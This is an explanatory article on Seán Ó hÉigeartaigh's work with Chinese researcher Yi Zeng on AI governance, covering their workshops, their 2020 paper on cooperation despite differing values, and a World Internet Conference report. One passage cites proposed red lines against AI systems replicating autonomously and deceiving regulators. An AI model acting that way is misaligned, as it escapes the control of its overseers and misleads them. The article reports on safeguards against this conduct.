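# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's work with Chinese AI governance researchers and his case for scientific dialogue

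## Who is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and how has he worked with Chinese researchers?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who works on the risks and governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary rules that shape how people develop and use AI. Since at least 2019 he has worked on these questions with Chinese colleagues, especially Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. The two have written a paper together, organised workshops, and led a 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

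Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues publicly against the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. He thinks the narrative is wrong and that it obstructs cooperation. His work with Zeng is a small practical test of whether such cooperation is possible.

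### Careers and posts

Ó hÉigeartaigh has a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin. He managed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology from 2011 to 2014, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge centre for research on AI. He was also the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies global risks from new technologies and human activity. According to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he worked on establishing CSER from 2013 to 2015, led its major research projects from 2015 to 2020, and was acting director from 2021 to 2023. In 2015 and 2016 he also helped to found CFI, a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley.

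He is now director of the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme (AI:FAR), which CSER and CFI run jointly. The University of Cambridge gives him that title, and China Daily (2025), reporting on an event that November, also called him a research professor. Some sources give misleading titles. The heading of SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), a speaker biography from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as director of CSER, but the text below it lists him as director of AI:FAR. Chinese organisers sometimes shorten his title to "programme director" of CFI, which sounds as if he runs the whole centre.

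A more consequential mix-up concerns which Chinese conference runs the international AI governance programme he co-leads. The Singapore biography and the CSaP profile both name the World AI Conference in Shanghai, but the organisers' records point to the World Internet Conference, a separate event. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh as the programme's two leads, and an April report in China Daily (2025) also calls him its co-lead. The two biographies are almost identical in wording, so they probably share a source that contained the error, and the organisers' version is more reliable.

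Zeng is a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation and directs its International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. He is also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). He still held that post in March 2026, when he chaired a symposium in Beijing for the World Internet Conference (2026) on the risks of the most capable AI systems. *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile from RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, also lists him as a member of the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on AI and of expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and international peace, according to a biography for a National Center for APEC event.

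According to the RAI UK profile, Zeng is a board member of China's national governance committee for next-generation AI and of the AI ethics sub-committee of its national science and technology ethics committee. These roles give his collaborations with foreign colleagues a possible route to Chinese officials. They also mean that he is less detached from his government than the word "academic" might suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh has some access to officials too, having advised the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the British government, up to ministerial level.

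### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are unofficial and involve people from different countries who do not represent their governments, such as scientists and former officials. The United States and China have had both kinds on AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites an intergovernmental meeting in Geneva and an agreement to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. It also cites the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial discussions between scientists. One of these produced a statement in Beijing with specific "red lines" for AI systems, including replicating autonomously and deceiving regulators.

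Scientists can write a list like that more easily than diplomats can. A diplomat who proposes a limit on AI commits a government to a position and has to clear the wording at home first. Because a scientist doesn't commit her government, she can suggest an idea and drop it the next day, concede a weakness in her own country's approach, and keep meeting her counterparts when relations between their governments are bad. But none of the participants can promise anything, so whatever they agree on has an effect only if one of them can take it to officials who will listen.

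Siddiqui and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security to prevent unintended detonations. They write that such cooperation typically starts with sustained dialogue. The case is good evidence that rivals can cooperate over a dangerous technology, but it doesn't show how much unofficial talks contributed.

Siddiqui and colleagues define Track II broadly, as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors "to build relationships and solve problems". That definition would cover many academic conferences, and they also apply the term to Henry Kissinger's 2023 discussions with Xi Jinping, a sitting head of state. A narrower definition is more useful for judging Ó hÉigeartaigh's record: private, repeated talks about a policy problem among people with some access to their governments.

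### The workshop of July 2019

The earliest recorded joint work is a workshop called Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI, held in Cambridge on 11 and 12 July 2019. It took place at CFI, according to a note from ZLAIRE's *Workshop at LCFI*, on a University of Luxembourg site. Huw Price, a philosopher at CFI, and Yang Liu, a Cambridge researcher, organised it. In its list of joint activities, Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance names Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh among the participants.

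CFI, CSER and the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College, Cambridge, supported the invitation-only workshop. The organisers wrote in CSER's announcement, *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI (Invite only)*, that good AI depends on several kinds of trust. Technologists and governments need to trust each other to work on regulation, and AI researchers and humanities scholars need to respect each other's knowledge. The organisers added that people in different cultures perceive and discuss these matters differently. The workshop was meant to address the resulting obstacles to international cooperation and to connect existing efforts at "trust-building dialogue between China and the West".

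The meeting's Western participants came mainly from British institutions. A footnote in the resulting paper, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), lists the participants' institutions: Cambridge and Bath from the United Kingdom; Peking University, Fudan, the University of Hong Kong and Keio from East Asia; the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. No American university is listed, although the authors were most worried about mistrust between the United States and China. The participants did have experience of projects in North America. The authors acknowledge that the participants could not represent the range of opinion in their regions, and they call the meeting a "small step" towards a network.

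The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Several said they had attended, or knew of, workshops on the geopolitical implications of Chinese progress in AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. They also described events where a main concern was "what should be done about China".

The authors don't say how many such meetings there were, who hosted them or when, and the rule of confidentiality prevents anyone from tracing the accounts to a speaker. Some of the participants were reporting what they had learned from others. The accounts are therefore weak evidence of how often Western organisers shut Chinese researchers out, but better evidence of how things looked to people who worked across the divide. The authors use them in that second way, as a sign of a "perception of mistrust". Closed meetings can also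 have ordinary reasons, since governments and their advisers on all sides discuss rivals in private. But a researcher who learns that colleagues have met to discuss her country without anyone from it has some reason to be wary of the next invitation.

Of the meetings that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng are known to have both attended up to 2022, this one comes closest to Track II in the narrower sense. It was private, had a confidentiality rule, and was meant to build trust between China and the West. But it fits only partly, because the known participants came from universities and research institutes, with no former ministers or generals among them, and the discussion focused on what academia could do to build trust. Its visible product was the 2020 research paper, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng and three co-authors argued that cooperation on AI does not require agreement on values.

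### The China-UK centre

Plans for a permanent institution predated the workshop. In April 2019, Zeng's centre announced a China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, or ChinUK, with a base at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The announcement, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), lists two lines of research: linking and analysing the many sets of AI ethics principles issued by organisations around the world, and technical work to build models for low-risk, high-safety AI.

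ChinUK opened in Beijing on 4 November 2019, led by Zeng and Price. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), Price exchanged a memorandum of understanding with Cheng-Lin Liu, vice-president of the Institute of Automation, and spoke at a first joint workshop alongside three CFI researchers. Price said that China would be a leader in AI and that its voice would be "just as important in global conversations" about the technology's effects. The guests included the head of digital and cyber policy at the British embassy and the deputy director of an AI research centre at China's science ministry.

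Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director after Price, whose term ran from 2019 to 2021, and the World Internet Conference still listed him in that post in July 2025. He was not a founding director or one of the speakers named at the launch.

ChinUK looks more like a network than an institute with a staff. Its two co-directors hold their main posts elsewhere, as do its collaborating fellows at Peking University, the Alan Turing Institute in London and other places. All six of its research fellows work at Zeng's Institute of Automation. The International Research Center's list of highlights has seven entries, the latest from 2021. They include two talks by Cambridge researchers at a 2020 workshop, a contribution by Zeng and Price to a policy dialogue between the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one joint publication, the 2020 paper. The list also includes the July 2019 workshop,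 which took place before ChinUK opened.

In 2021 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh founded a series of translations on AI ethics, governance and sustainable development. CSER said the aim was to bring influential papers and reports to a global audience. They had already published their own paper in both Chinese and English. All this is scholarly exchange, and nobody involved was negotiating or rehearsing a negotiation. It may still help prepare for diplomacy, since people who negotiate over AI need to have read the same documents.

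### The public workshops of 2021 and 2022

The 2019 meeting became the first in a series, with three meetings in four years and none in 2020, although Cambridge has called the series annual. Contacts continued in 2020. That December, Zeng moderated a session on the safety of data and AI at a Tsinghua University forum, and Danit Gal of CFI was the session's first keynote speaker, according to the *Agenda* of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG).

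Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh organised the second workshop themselves, held on 4 December 2021. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* lists four hosts: Zeng's centre, CFI, Tsinghua's Center for AI Governance, and the AI for SDGs Cooperation Network, which Zeng leads and which is named after the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The announcement gives the workshop's aims but no speakers.

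It was very probably part of Tsinghua's yearly forum on AI governance, held on 4 and 5 December. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021) lists "cross-cultural trust in AI" among the session topics, and I-AIIG's *About the Forum* lists CFI and the Institute of Automation as partners. Two Chinese vice ministers and a deputy director-general from the foreign ministry's arms control department spoke at the opening, and Tsinghua University (2021) expected more than 500 participants. Officials who address an audience of that size, with a live stream running, give their government's position. They cannot try out a concession, which is the main thing a private meeting would allow them to do.

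The third workshop, on 9 December 2022, is the best documented. CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) confirms that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-chaired it. The date again coincides with Tsinghua's forum, which was held online that year, and I-AIIG's *About the Forum* lists Zeng's centre among the partners, so this workshop too was probably one of the forum's sessions. The chairs asked the panel which values countries share, which fields of AI are risky enough to need special attention, what each country's governance priorities are, and how to build an inclusive global network.

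The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* lists eight invited speakers:

- Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat in San Francisco
- David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute
- Ang Tee Wee of UNESCO's Beijing office
- Danit Gal of CFI, a former UN adviser on AI
- Andrey Neznamov, chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics and a manager at Sberbank, the Russian bank
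- Michael Witbrock of the University of Auckland
- Arthur Gwagwa of Utrecht University
- Samuel Curtis of The Future Society, a non-profit organisation

None of the eight came from a Chinese university, company or ministry, so Zeng, the chair, was the only representative of a Chinese institution on the programme. Participation was considerably broader than in 2019, with Africa, Latin America and Russia now represented, but there was less dialogue between China and the West.

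CSER advertised the event openly, and the organisers put recordings of the 2021 and 2022 talks on YouTube. These were public workshops and count as Track II only under the loosest definition. Anyone can check what the speakers said, and students or officials who would never be invited can watch. But the 2019 participants could talk about being excluded from other meetings because they would not be named, and speakers on a recorded panel don't have that protection.

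## Why did he and Yi Zeng argue that cooperation can survive disagreement?

In May 2020, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng published a paper in *Philosophy & Technology* with Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu and Zhe Liu, drawing on the Cambridge workshop of the previous summer. They were responding to a common view that China and the West have values too different for them to govern AI together. They argued that much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding, that people can agree on practical rules without sharing values, and that scholars have influenced powerful governments before.

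They did not want the same rules everywhere. In healthcare, for example, cultures may weigh the trade-offs differently, and regional standards might be necessary. They thought agreement mattered much more for military AI, because automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than people can judge what is happening. A country might gain an advantage from such a system while making everyone, including itself, less safe.

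### How much mistrust comes from misunderstanding?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that mistrust owes more to misunderstanding, and less to fundamental disagreement, "than is often supposed". Language is one cause of misunderstanding. Many Chinese researchers read English but few Western researchers read Chinese, so knowledge flows mostly one way. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Several Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China, for their part, tended to treat the United States as if it represented the whole West.

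The most detailed example concerns the Chinese government's 2017 plan for developing AI. According to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-foreign minister, the plan's Chinese wording set a goal for 2030 of being "a primary AI innovation center" globally. Some English versions had "the world's primary AI innovation center" instead. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI" and that the Chinese government had said so itself.

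The translation explains only part of this. Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "a" and "the", and neither choice is an obvious error. The authors conceded that the change was "not substantial in one sense", although they thought the original had softer connotations. Schmidt then made a bigger change that a more careful translation could not have prevented, since even "the world's primary AI innovation center" doesn't refer to dominating industries.

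Some people also stand to gain from the harsher reading. Gabbott reports in the Noema article *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that Schmidt went on to head a US national commission on AI and security, and that his venture capital firm invested in companies with federal contracts. That doesn't show that Schmidt misread the plan on purpose, but Ó hÉigeartaigh told Gabbott he was concerned that people use the need to "stay ahead of China" to justify moving too fast. If he is right, better information will not remove all the mistrust.

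The authors also thought that China's own economic and social needs were the main motive for the plan. Later evidence is mixed. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described a goal that fits their reading, though he expected China to miss it. Fu told reporters in Paris that China was "focused on domestic development", according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025). She is hardly an independent source, since she is a former official, was quoted in state media, and first raised the translation problem.

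The Jamestown Foundation (2025), another American think tank, concluded that Beijing wants both to spread AI through the economy and to make breakthroughs at the frontier. It said Chinese leaders treat the two goals as "mutually reinforcing, not competing". The domestic motive, even if real, therefore isn't evidence against China also trying to lead.

### Privacy, social credit and the Beijing AI Principles

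Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng challenged the belief that China lets companies do as they like with personal data. They pointed out that the Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 of them that November for failing to meet privacy standards. A month later, another ministry listed 41 apps that had to change how they handled data.

These cases are good evidence that Chinese regulators restrain companies, but weak evidence about the state. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared Chinese and European AI principles and found that both promote privacy but define it differently. European rules protect people's data from companies and governments, while Chinese rules protect it from companies and criminals but leave the state full access. The common Western picture was wrong about Chinese companies but roughly right about the Chinese government,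 which worries Western critics most.

The authors made a similar correction about China's social credit system, which Western media often presented as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Citing several studies, they described separate platforms, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores. Many of the measures targeted fraud and corruption in local government. Even without a single score, a patchwork of blacklists can seriously harm the people on them. The authors accepted that some concerns were probably justified. They also expected the system to change, so their account is best read as describing the system in 2020.

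Their third example was the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019. These call for AI to benefit all humankind and to respect "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", much as Western documents do. The wording was still similar in July 2025, when an action plan from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the language of safety, fairness and open cooperation. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, found the same themes across more than 100 sets of principles in a database that Zeng and colleagues compiled. But he relied on his own reading of the database's keywords, and documents can use the same keyword to mean different things.

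Fung and Etienne note, for example, that fairness in the European guidelines means protecting individuals and vulnerable groups, while the Chinese principles link it to upgrading all industries, reducing regional disparities and preventing data monopolies. The European requirements are worded as obligations for developers, whereas the Chinese wording is to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". Fung and Etienne attribute these differences to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. This is the kind of sweeping contrast that the 2020 paper warned against, so their comparison of the texts is more convincing than their explanation. The problem extends beyond China and Europe. Participants in the study *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that widely adopted ethics frameworks often fail in other settings because they rest on particular cultural assumptions about harm and fairness.

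Gabbott notes that China's use of AI surveillance against minorities falls far short of the Beijing principles. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had already named the tracking of Uighur Muslims as a possible cause of mistrust, and distrust of the Chinese government for that reason does not come from misunderstanding.

The claim about misunderstanding is therefore only partly supported. The paper shows that serious misconceptions exist on both sides. But the claim compares the effects of misconceptions and real disagreements, and the paper measures neither. A direct test would be to correct people's beliefs about the other country and see whether their trust rises.

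### Agreeing on practice without agreeing on values

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng argued that even if the differences in values are deep and permanent, people can often still agree on what to do. This part of their argument doesn't depend on how much of the mistrust is mistaken. They used two ideas from law and political philosophy to explain how such agreement is possible.

The idea of an incompletely theorised agreement comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in a legal dispute agree on the result and a fairly narrow reason for it, without trying to settle the deeper principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Two judges may decide a case the same way even though one cares most about liberty and the other about welfare.

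In John Rawls's overlapping consensus, by contrast, people with conflicting moral or religious doctrines endorse the same principle, each for reasons found within their own doctrine. A Western liberal, for example, may defend privacy because individuals have a right to run their own lives. A Buddhist may defend it as a protection against greed and other human evils, without giving the individual the same importance. Zeng made a similar point when the paper came out, quoting the Analects of Confucius in CSER's announcement: "Be in harmony, yet be different."

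The authors cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that states can cooperate this way. It's a weak example, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives a better one. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The two governments disagreed about almost everything, but neither wanted an accidental nuclear war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

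Sunstein also recognised the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstract formula such as "freedom of speech" and leave open how it applies. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a reference site, notes that such agreements can hide large disagreements about particular cases. This is a problem for the 2020 paper because its argument depends on agreement about concrete practices, while its main evidence of common ground in AI, the Beijing AI Principles, is an agreement on abstractions.

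Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng also addressed an objection from the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong. In *What Should We Share?* (2009), Wong argued that a shared norm is worth having only if people can legitimately condemn those who break it. He thought attempts to build norms across cultures fail this test. If each culture may interpret the norm for itself, almost any conduct can satisfy it. If the meaning is fixed but each culture supplies its own moral justification, rival traditions within each culture will disagree. Some Confucian or utilitarian arguments will support the norm while others reject it, and there is no neutral way to decide between them.

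Supporters can avoid this by appealing to self-interest, for instance by telling the Chinese government that internet surveillance is bad for China. But Wong says a government that ignored this advice could be accused only of incompetence, not wrongdoing. He concluded that shared norms are either "open" to conflicting meanings or too "thin" to have moral force, and proposed looking for shared values instead, such as human flourishing.

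Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues agreed that a norm without much moral content would be worrying, as would one that a single culture pressed on others with pragmatic arguments. They had in mind norms that several traditions support, each for serious reasons. Such a norm should be more robust than one with a single foundation, because it survives if one of its justifications fails. Their example was human rights, which both Western and Buddhist thinkers have found grounds for.

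This answers the charge of thinness better than the charge of openness. For example, Chinese and European officials both endorse privacy and can justify it, but they still disagree about whether it limits the state. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, published in the same journal later in 2020, Wong warned that bad actors can exploit such differences by claiming that their culture has no concept of privacy or puts state intervention first.

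But Wong's standard may be too demanding for safety agreements. Two governments that agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions need to know what would count as a breach, and each must expect to lose by committing one, but they don't need to be able to condemn each other morally. His objection is therefore stronger against broad ethical principles than against specific rules on dangers that both sides fear.

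Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who was a colleague of Ó hÉigeartaigh's at CSER, reached a compatible view in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), where they applied Sunstein's idea to the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its long-term risks. They warned that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties never establish where their agreement ends and a change in the technology may expose their differences. They thought the worst outcome would be a vague promise of "responsible AI development", which would discourage debate about principles without producing any policy. They preferred something like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

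### Can scholars move powerful states?

Agreement among scholars matters little if governments and companies ignore it, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng drew on the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts across countries whose shared understanding of a problem can shape policy. They cited a study of Cold War arms control experts and another of the scientists who helped governments coordinate protection of the ozone layer.

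Stix and Maas describe how the arms control experts succeeded. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an early proposal for international control of atomic weapons, had failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists came together to oppose defences against ballistic missiles and developed a new account of how nuclear deterrence worked. They agreed on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with Soviet scientists and won over key officials in Washington. Their work prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

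Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Gabbott another precedent, the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He said that American and Soviet scientists kept exchanging views throughout, even when their governments seemed far from trusting each other. Pugwash is good evidence that scientists can keep talking through a long confrontation. He didn't address, in that remark, whether the talks changed what governments did.

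Only some of the conditions behind these successes exist in AI. The 1972 treaty covered one type of weapon, which two governments controlled. Private companies build most advanced AI, and the same system can have civilian and military uses. The ozone scientists could measure the damage and trace it to particular chemicals that industry could replace. AI experts still disagree about which dangers are most serious, and no single substance or device causes them. The precedents apply best to narrow problems such as nuclear command, where the danger is clear and governments control the systems.

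The paper's examples from AI itself show more limited influence. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage. Academics in several countries supported them, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Campaigners also helped to put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda, and by late 2018, 28 countries supported a ban. But the campaign did not restrain the main military powers. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed a ban, while China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development or production.

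*AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay by Yaqi Li, finds that research cooperation on AI governance grew while cooperation between the governments broke down. Li's main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, which has held twelve rounds since 2019 and produced a joint glossary of AI terms. But there is no mechanism for bringing those definitions into the work of the US standards agency, and American participants in such dialogues move in different professional circles from the security specialists who advise Congress.

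Li describes a different difficulty in China, where research institutions are closer to the state. This closeness gives Chinese scholars a better chance of being heard at home, but foreign colleagues may wonder whether a scholar is expressing a personal view or the government's. The same question applies to Zeng's work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, because Zeng sits on national committees.

Li also doubted that the two governments would set up a framework for AI cooperation under the current US administration. They have since taken a small step, agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether scholars had any part in that decision.

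### Have academic ties outlasted political tension?

Joint publications are a rough measure of whether scientists keep working together when their governments disagree. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it has kept that position since, through a trade war and a serious debate in the first Trump administration about barring Chinese students.

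This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that academics can keep working together when politicians can't, but with large qualifications. Only a small share of American papers on AI safety have a foreign co-author, though China is the most common partner country among those that do. Bucknall and colleagues' chart also leaves out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so it covers almost none of the period after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

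Gabbott, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2022, writes that American and Chinese researchers still led the world in joint AI papers but were producing fewer of them as tension grew. That count covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't contradict the figures for safety research. Gabbott also cites a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, in which more than 42 per cent of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them. Academic ties have survived, but political tension has probably weakened them.

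### What the authors recommended, and the limits they admitted

Most of the paper's recommendations are things that universities can do without waiting for governments:

- **Joint research.** Scholars from different regions could compare their hopes and fears about AI, and work out which issues need global rules. The authors thought that agreement on outcomes to avoid might be the easiest place to start.
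- **Translation.** Important papers and policy documents should appear in several languages, with more than one good translation of the most important, so that readers can compare the nuances.
- **Conferences.** Major meetings should alternate between continents, which would spread the cost of travel and reduce the effect of visa restrictions on any one group.
- **Exchanges.** Universities should set up joint programmes for doctoral students and young researchers. The authors knew of hardly any that dealt with AI ethics and governance.

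Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acted on the second of these with their translation series. Joint research needs more caution than the paper suggests. It encouraged researchers to share expertise and datasets on AI safety, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also make systems more capable, and that testing a model for dangerous knowledge of weapons can expose state secrets. They recommend starting with safer subjects, such as ways to verify that each side is keeping an agreement.

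Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng acknowledged that academic work can only do so much. They wrote that political tension and unequal power were probably serious barriers in their own right, beyond misunderstanding and differences in values, but left those two barriers for later research to analyze. This is a large omission in an argument about the United States and China. Two governments may understand each other perfectly, and even share some values, and still refuse to cooperate because each fears the other will gain more.

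They also acknowledged that more powerful AI could change the problem. Most experts at the time expected AI with greater-than-human intelligence to be decades away, and the authors noted that building the necessary cooperation might also take decades. Many forecasts are now much shorter. Such systems would also challenge the paper's central idea. If developers have to build human values into a machine, somebody has to choose those values, and the authors accepted that this would make global agreement on values much more urgent. They suggested that designers might also find ways for a system to respect values that people do not share, but did not say how.

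## What did their programme at the World Internet Conference produce?

By 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh were leading the AI Safety and Governance Program of the World Internet Conference, an organisation with close ties to the Chinese government. The programme's main product so far is a report calling for a global system, centred on the United Nations, to manage the risks of AI. The report treats the most extreme risks seriously, but it also repeats several Chinese government positions. Its list of authors gives only a rough idea of who wrote what.

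### The conference and its ties to the state

The conference began in 2014 as a summit in Wuzhen, a town in Zhejiang province, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). It became an international organisation in July 2022. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the organisation's six founders. One is the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators worldwide. The other five are Chinese: the national computer emergency response team, the China Internet Network Information Center, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute.

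The state has a larger role in the conference than that list suggests. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, organises the conference, which is China's highest-profile forum on governing cyberspace. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2026 summit with a speech against a "digital iron curtain", according to *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

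The summit also has a permanent theme, "jointly building a community with a shared future in cyberspace", which adapts a slogan the Chinese government uses for its vision of world order. Ren Xianliang, the conference's secretary-general, said the conference would keep working to win wider acceptance for the idea, according to *开源开放 共建共享* (2026), a review of the 2026 summit in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily.

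The conference set up a committee on AI at its 2024 summit. China Daily (2025) reported that it had more than 190 members from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, was its first chief chair, and Zeng and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall were among the co-chairs. The committee has three programmes, on technical standards, on industry, and on safety and governance.

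### The programme's work in 2025

The programme's first report was about using AI for sustainable development. According to China Daily, more than 30 experts discussed a draft in Beijing on 20 March 2025, where Zeng chaired the meeting and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the closing remarks. The draft contained over 30 case studies, and speakers presented examples such as an AI model for emergency medicine in rural areas.

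The conference released the finished report in Hong Kong on 14 April, and Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke to a workshop there by video link. He asked how richer countries could work with low- and middle-income countries so that those countries also benefit from AI. China Daily quoted him comparing AI to a "hammer" that people need to wield with care, and reported that he praised the case studies. These mild remarks show little about his views on the most dangerous systems.

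The second report dealt with those more directly. At a seminar in Beijing on 20 June, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave one of two keynote speeches on a draft framework for global AI safety. Participants came from Cambridge, Tsinghua, Tencent, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations and elsewhere. China Daily reported that they discussed "tiered risk response", which became a central idea of the final text. He and Zeng presented that text at Wuzhen on 8 November.

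The seminars were working meetings on a draft, and the conference publicised them afterwards, so none of this was Track II dialogue in the narrow sense. Companies, state think tanks and UN agencies took part, which gave the programme a wider reach than the 2019 Cambridge workshop. But nobody from an American university or a leading American AI company contributed to the November report.

### Four problems and some borrowed solutions

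Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the November report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, around four problems:

- AI changes too quickly and unpredictably for rule-makers to keep up.
- Countries differ greatly in their technical capacity and in what they want from AI governance.
- Governments, companies, researchers and the public all have a part to play, but nobody has settled who is accountable for what.
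- Geopolitical and ideological rivalry divides the countries that would have to cooperate.

On the second problem, they point out that only seven of the UN's 193 members have joined all seven of the main recent AI governance initiatives, while 118 have joined none. Some of their other numbers are weaker. For example, they write that AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but the count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news coverage, so part of the rise reflects growing media interest in AI.

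They also put private investment in AI in 2024 at $10.91 billion in the United States and $930 million in China. The figures in their source, Stanford's AI Index, are $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion. The ratio is right, but both amounts are ten times too small, probably because someone made a mistake converting from the Chinese unit of a hundred million. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng had warned about a possible tenfold error in American figures for Chinese spending.

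For solutions, Zeng and colleagues looked to international bodies in other fields.

| Field | Body | What they want to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspections combined with technical help, and early notice of accidents |
| Climate | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Repeated scientific assessments that inform policy |
| Trade | World Trade Organization | Binding settlement of disputes |
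| Health | World Health Organization | Reporting of outbreaks and a coordinated emergency response |
| Aviation and shipping | International Civil Aviation Organization and International Maritime Organization | Shared technical standards and investigation of accidents |

They accept that AI is too different for these models to be copied directly, but they describe how the institutions are supposed to work. The World Trade Organization's appeals body, for instance, has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. A powerful member that dislikes a binding AI body could likewise stop it from working.

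The nuclear example also combines two different arrangements. The agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments review each other's reports on their power plants. Of the two, Zeng and colleagues choose peer review for their proposed AI body. Rivals would accept it more readily than inspections, but it would be less likely to catch a government hiding something.

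### Loss of control and the monitoring of frontier models

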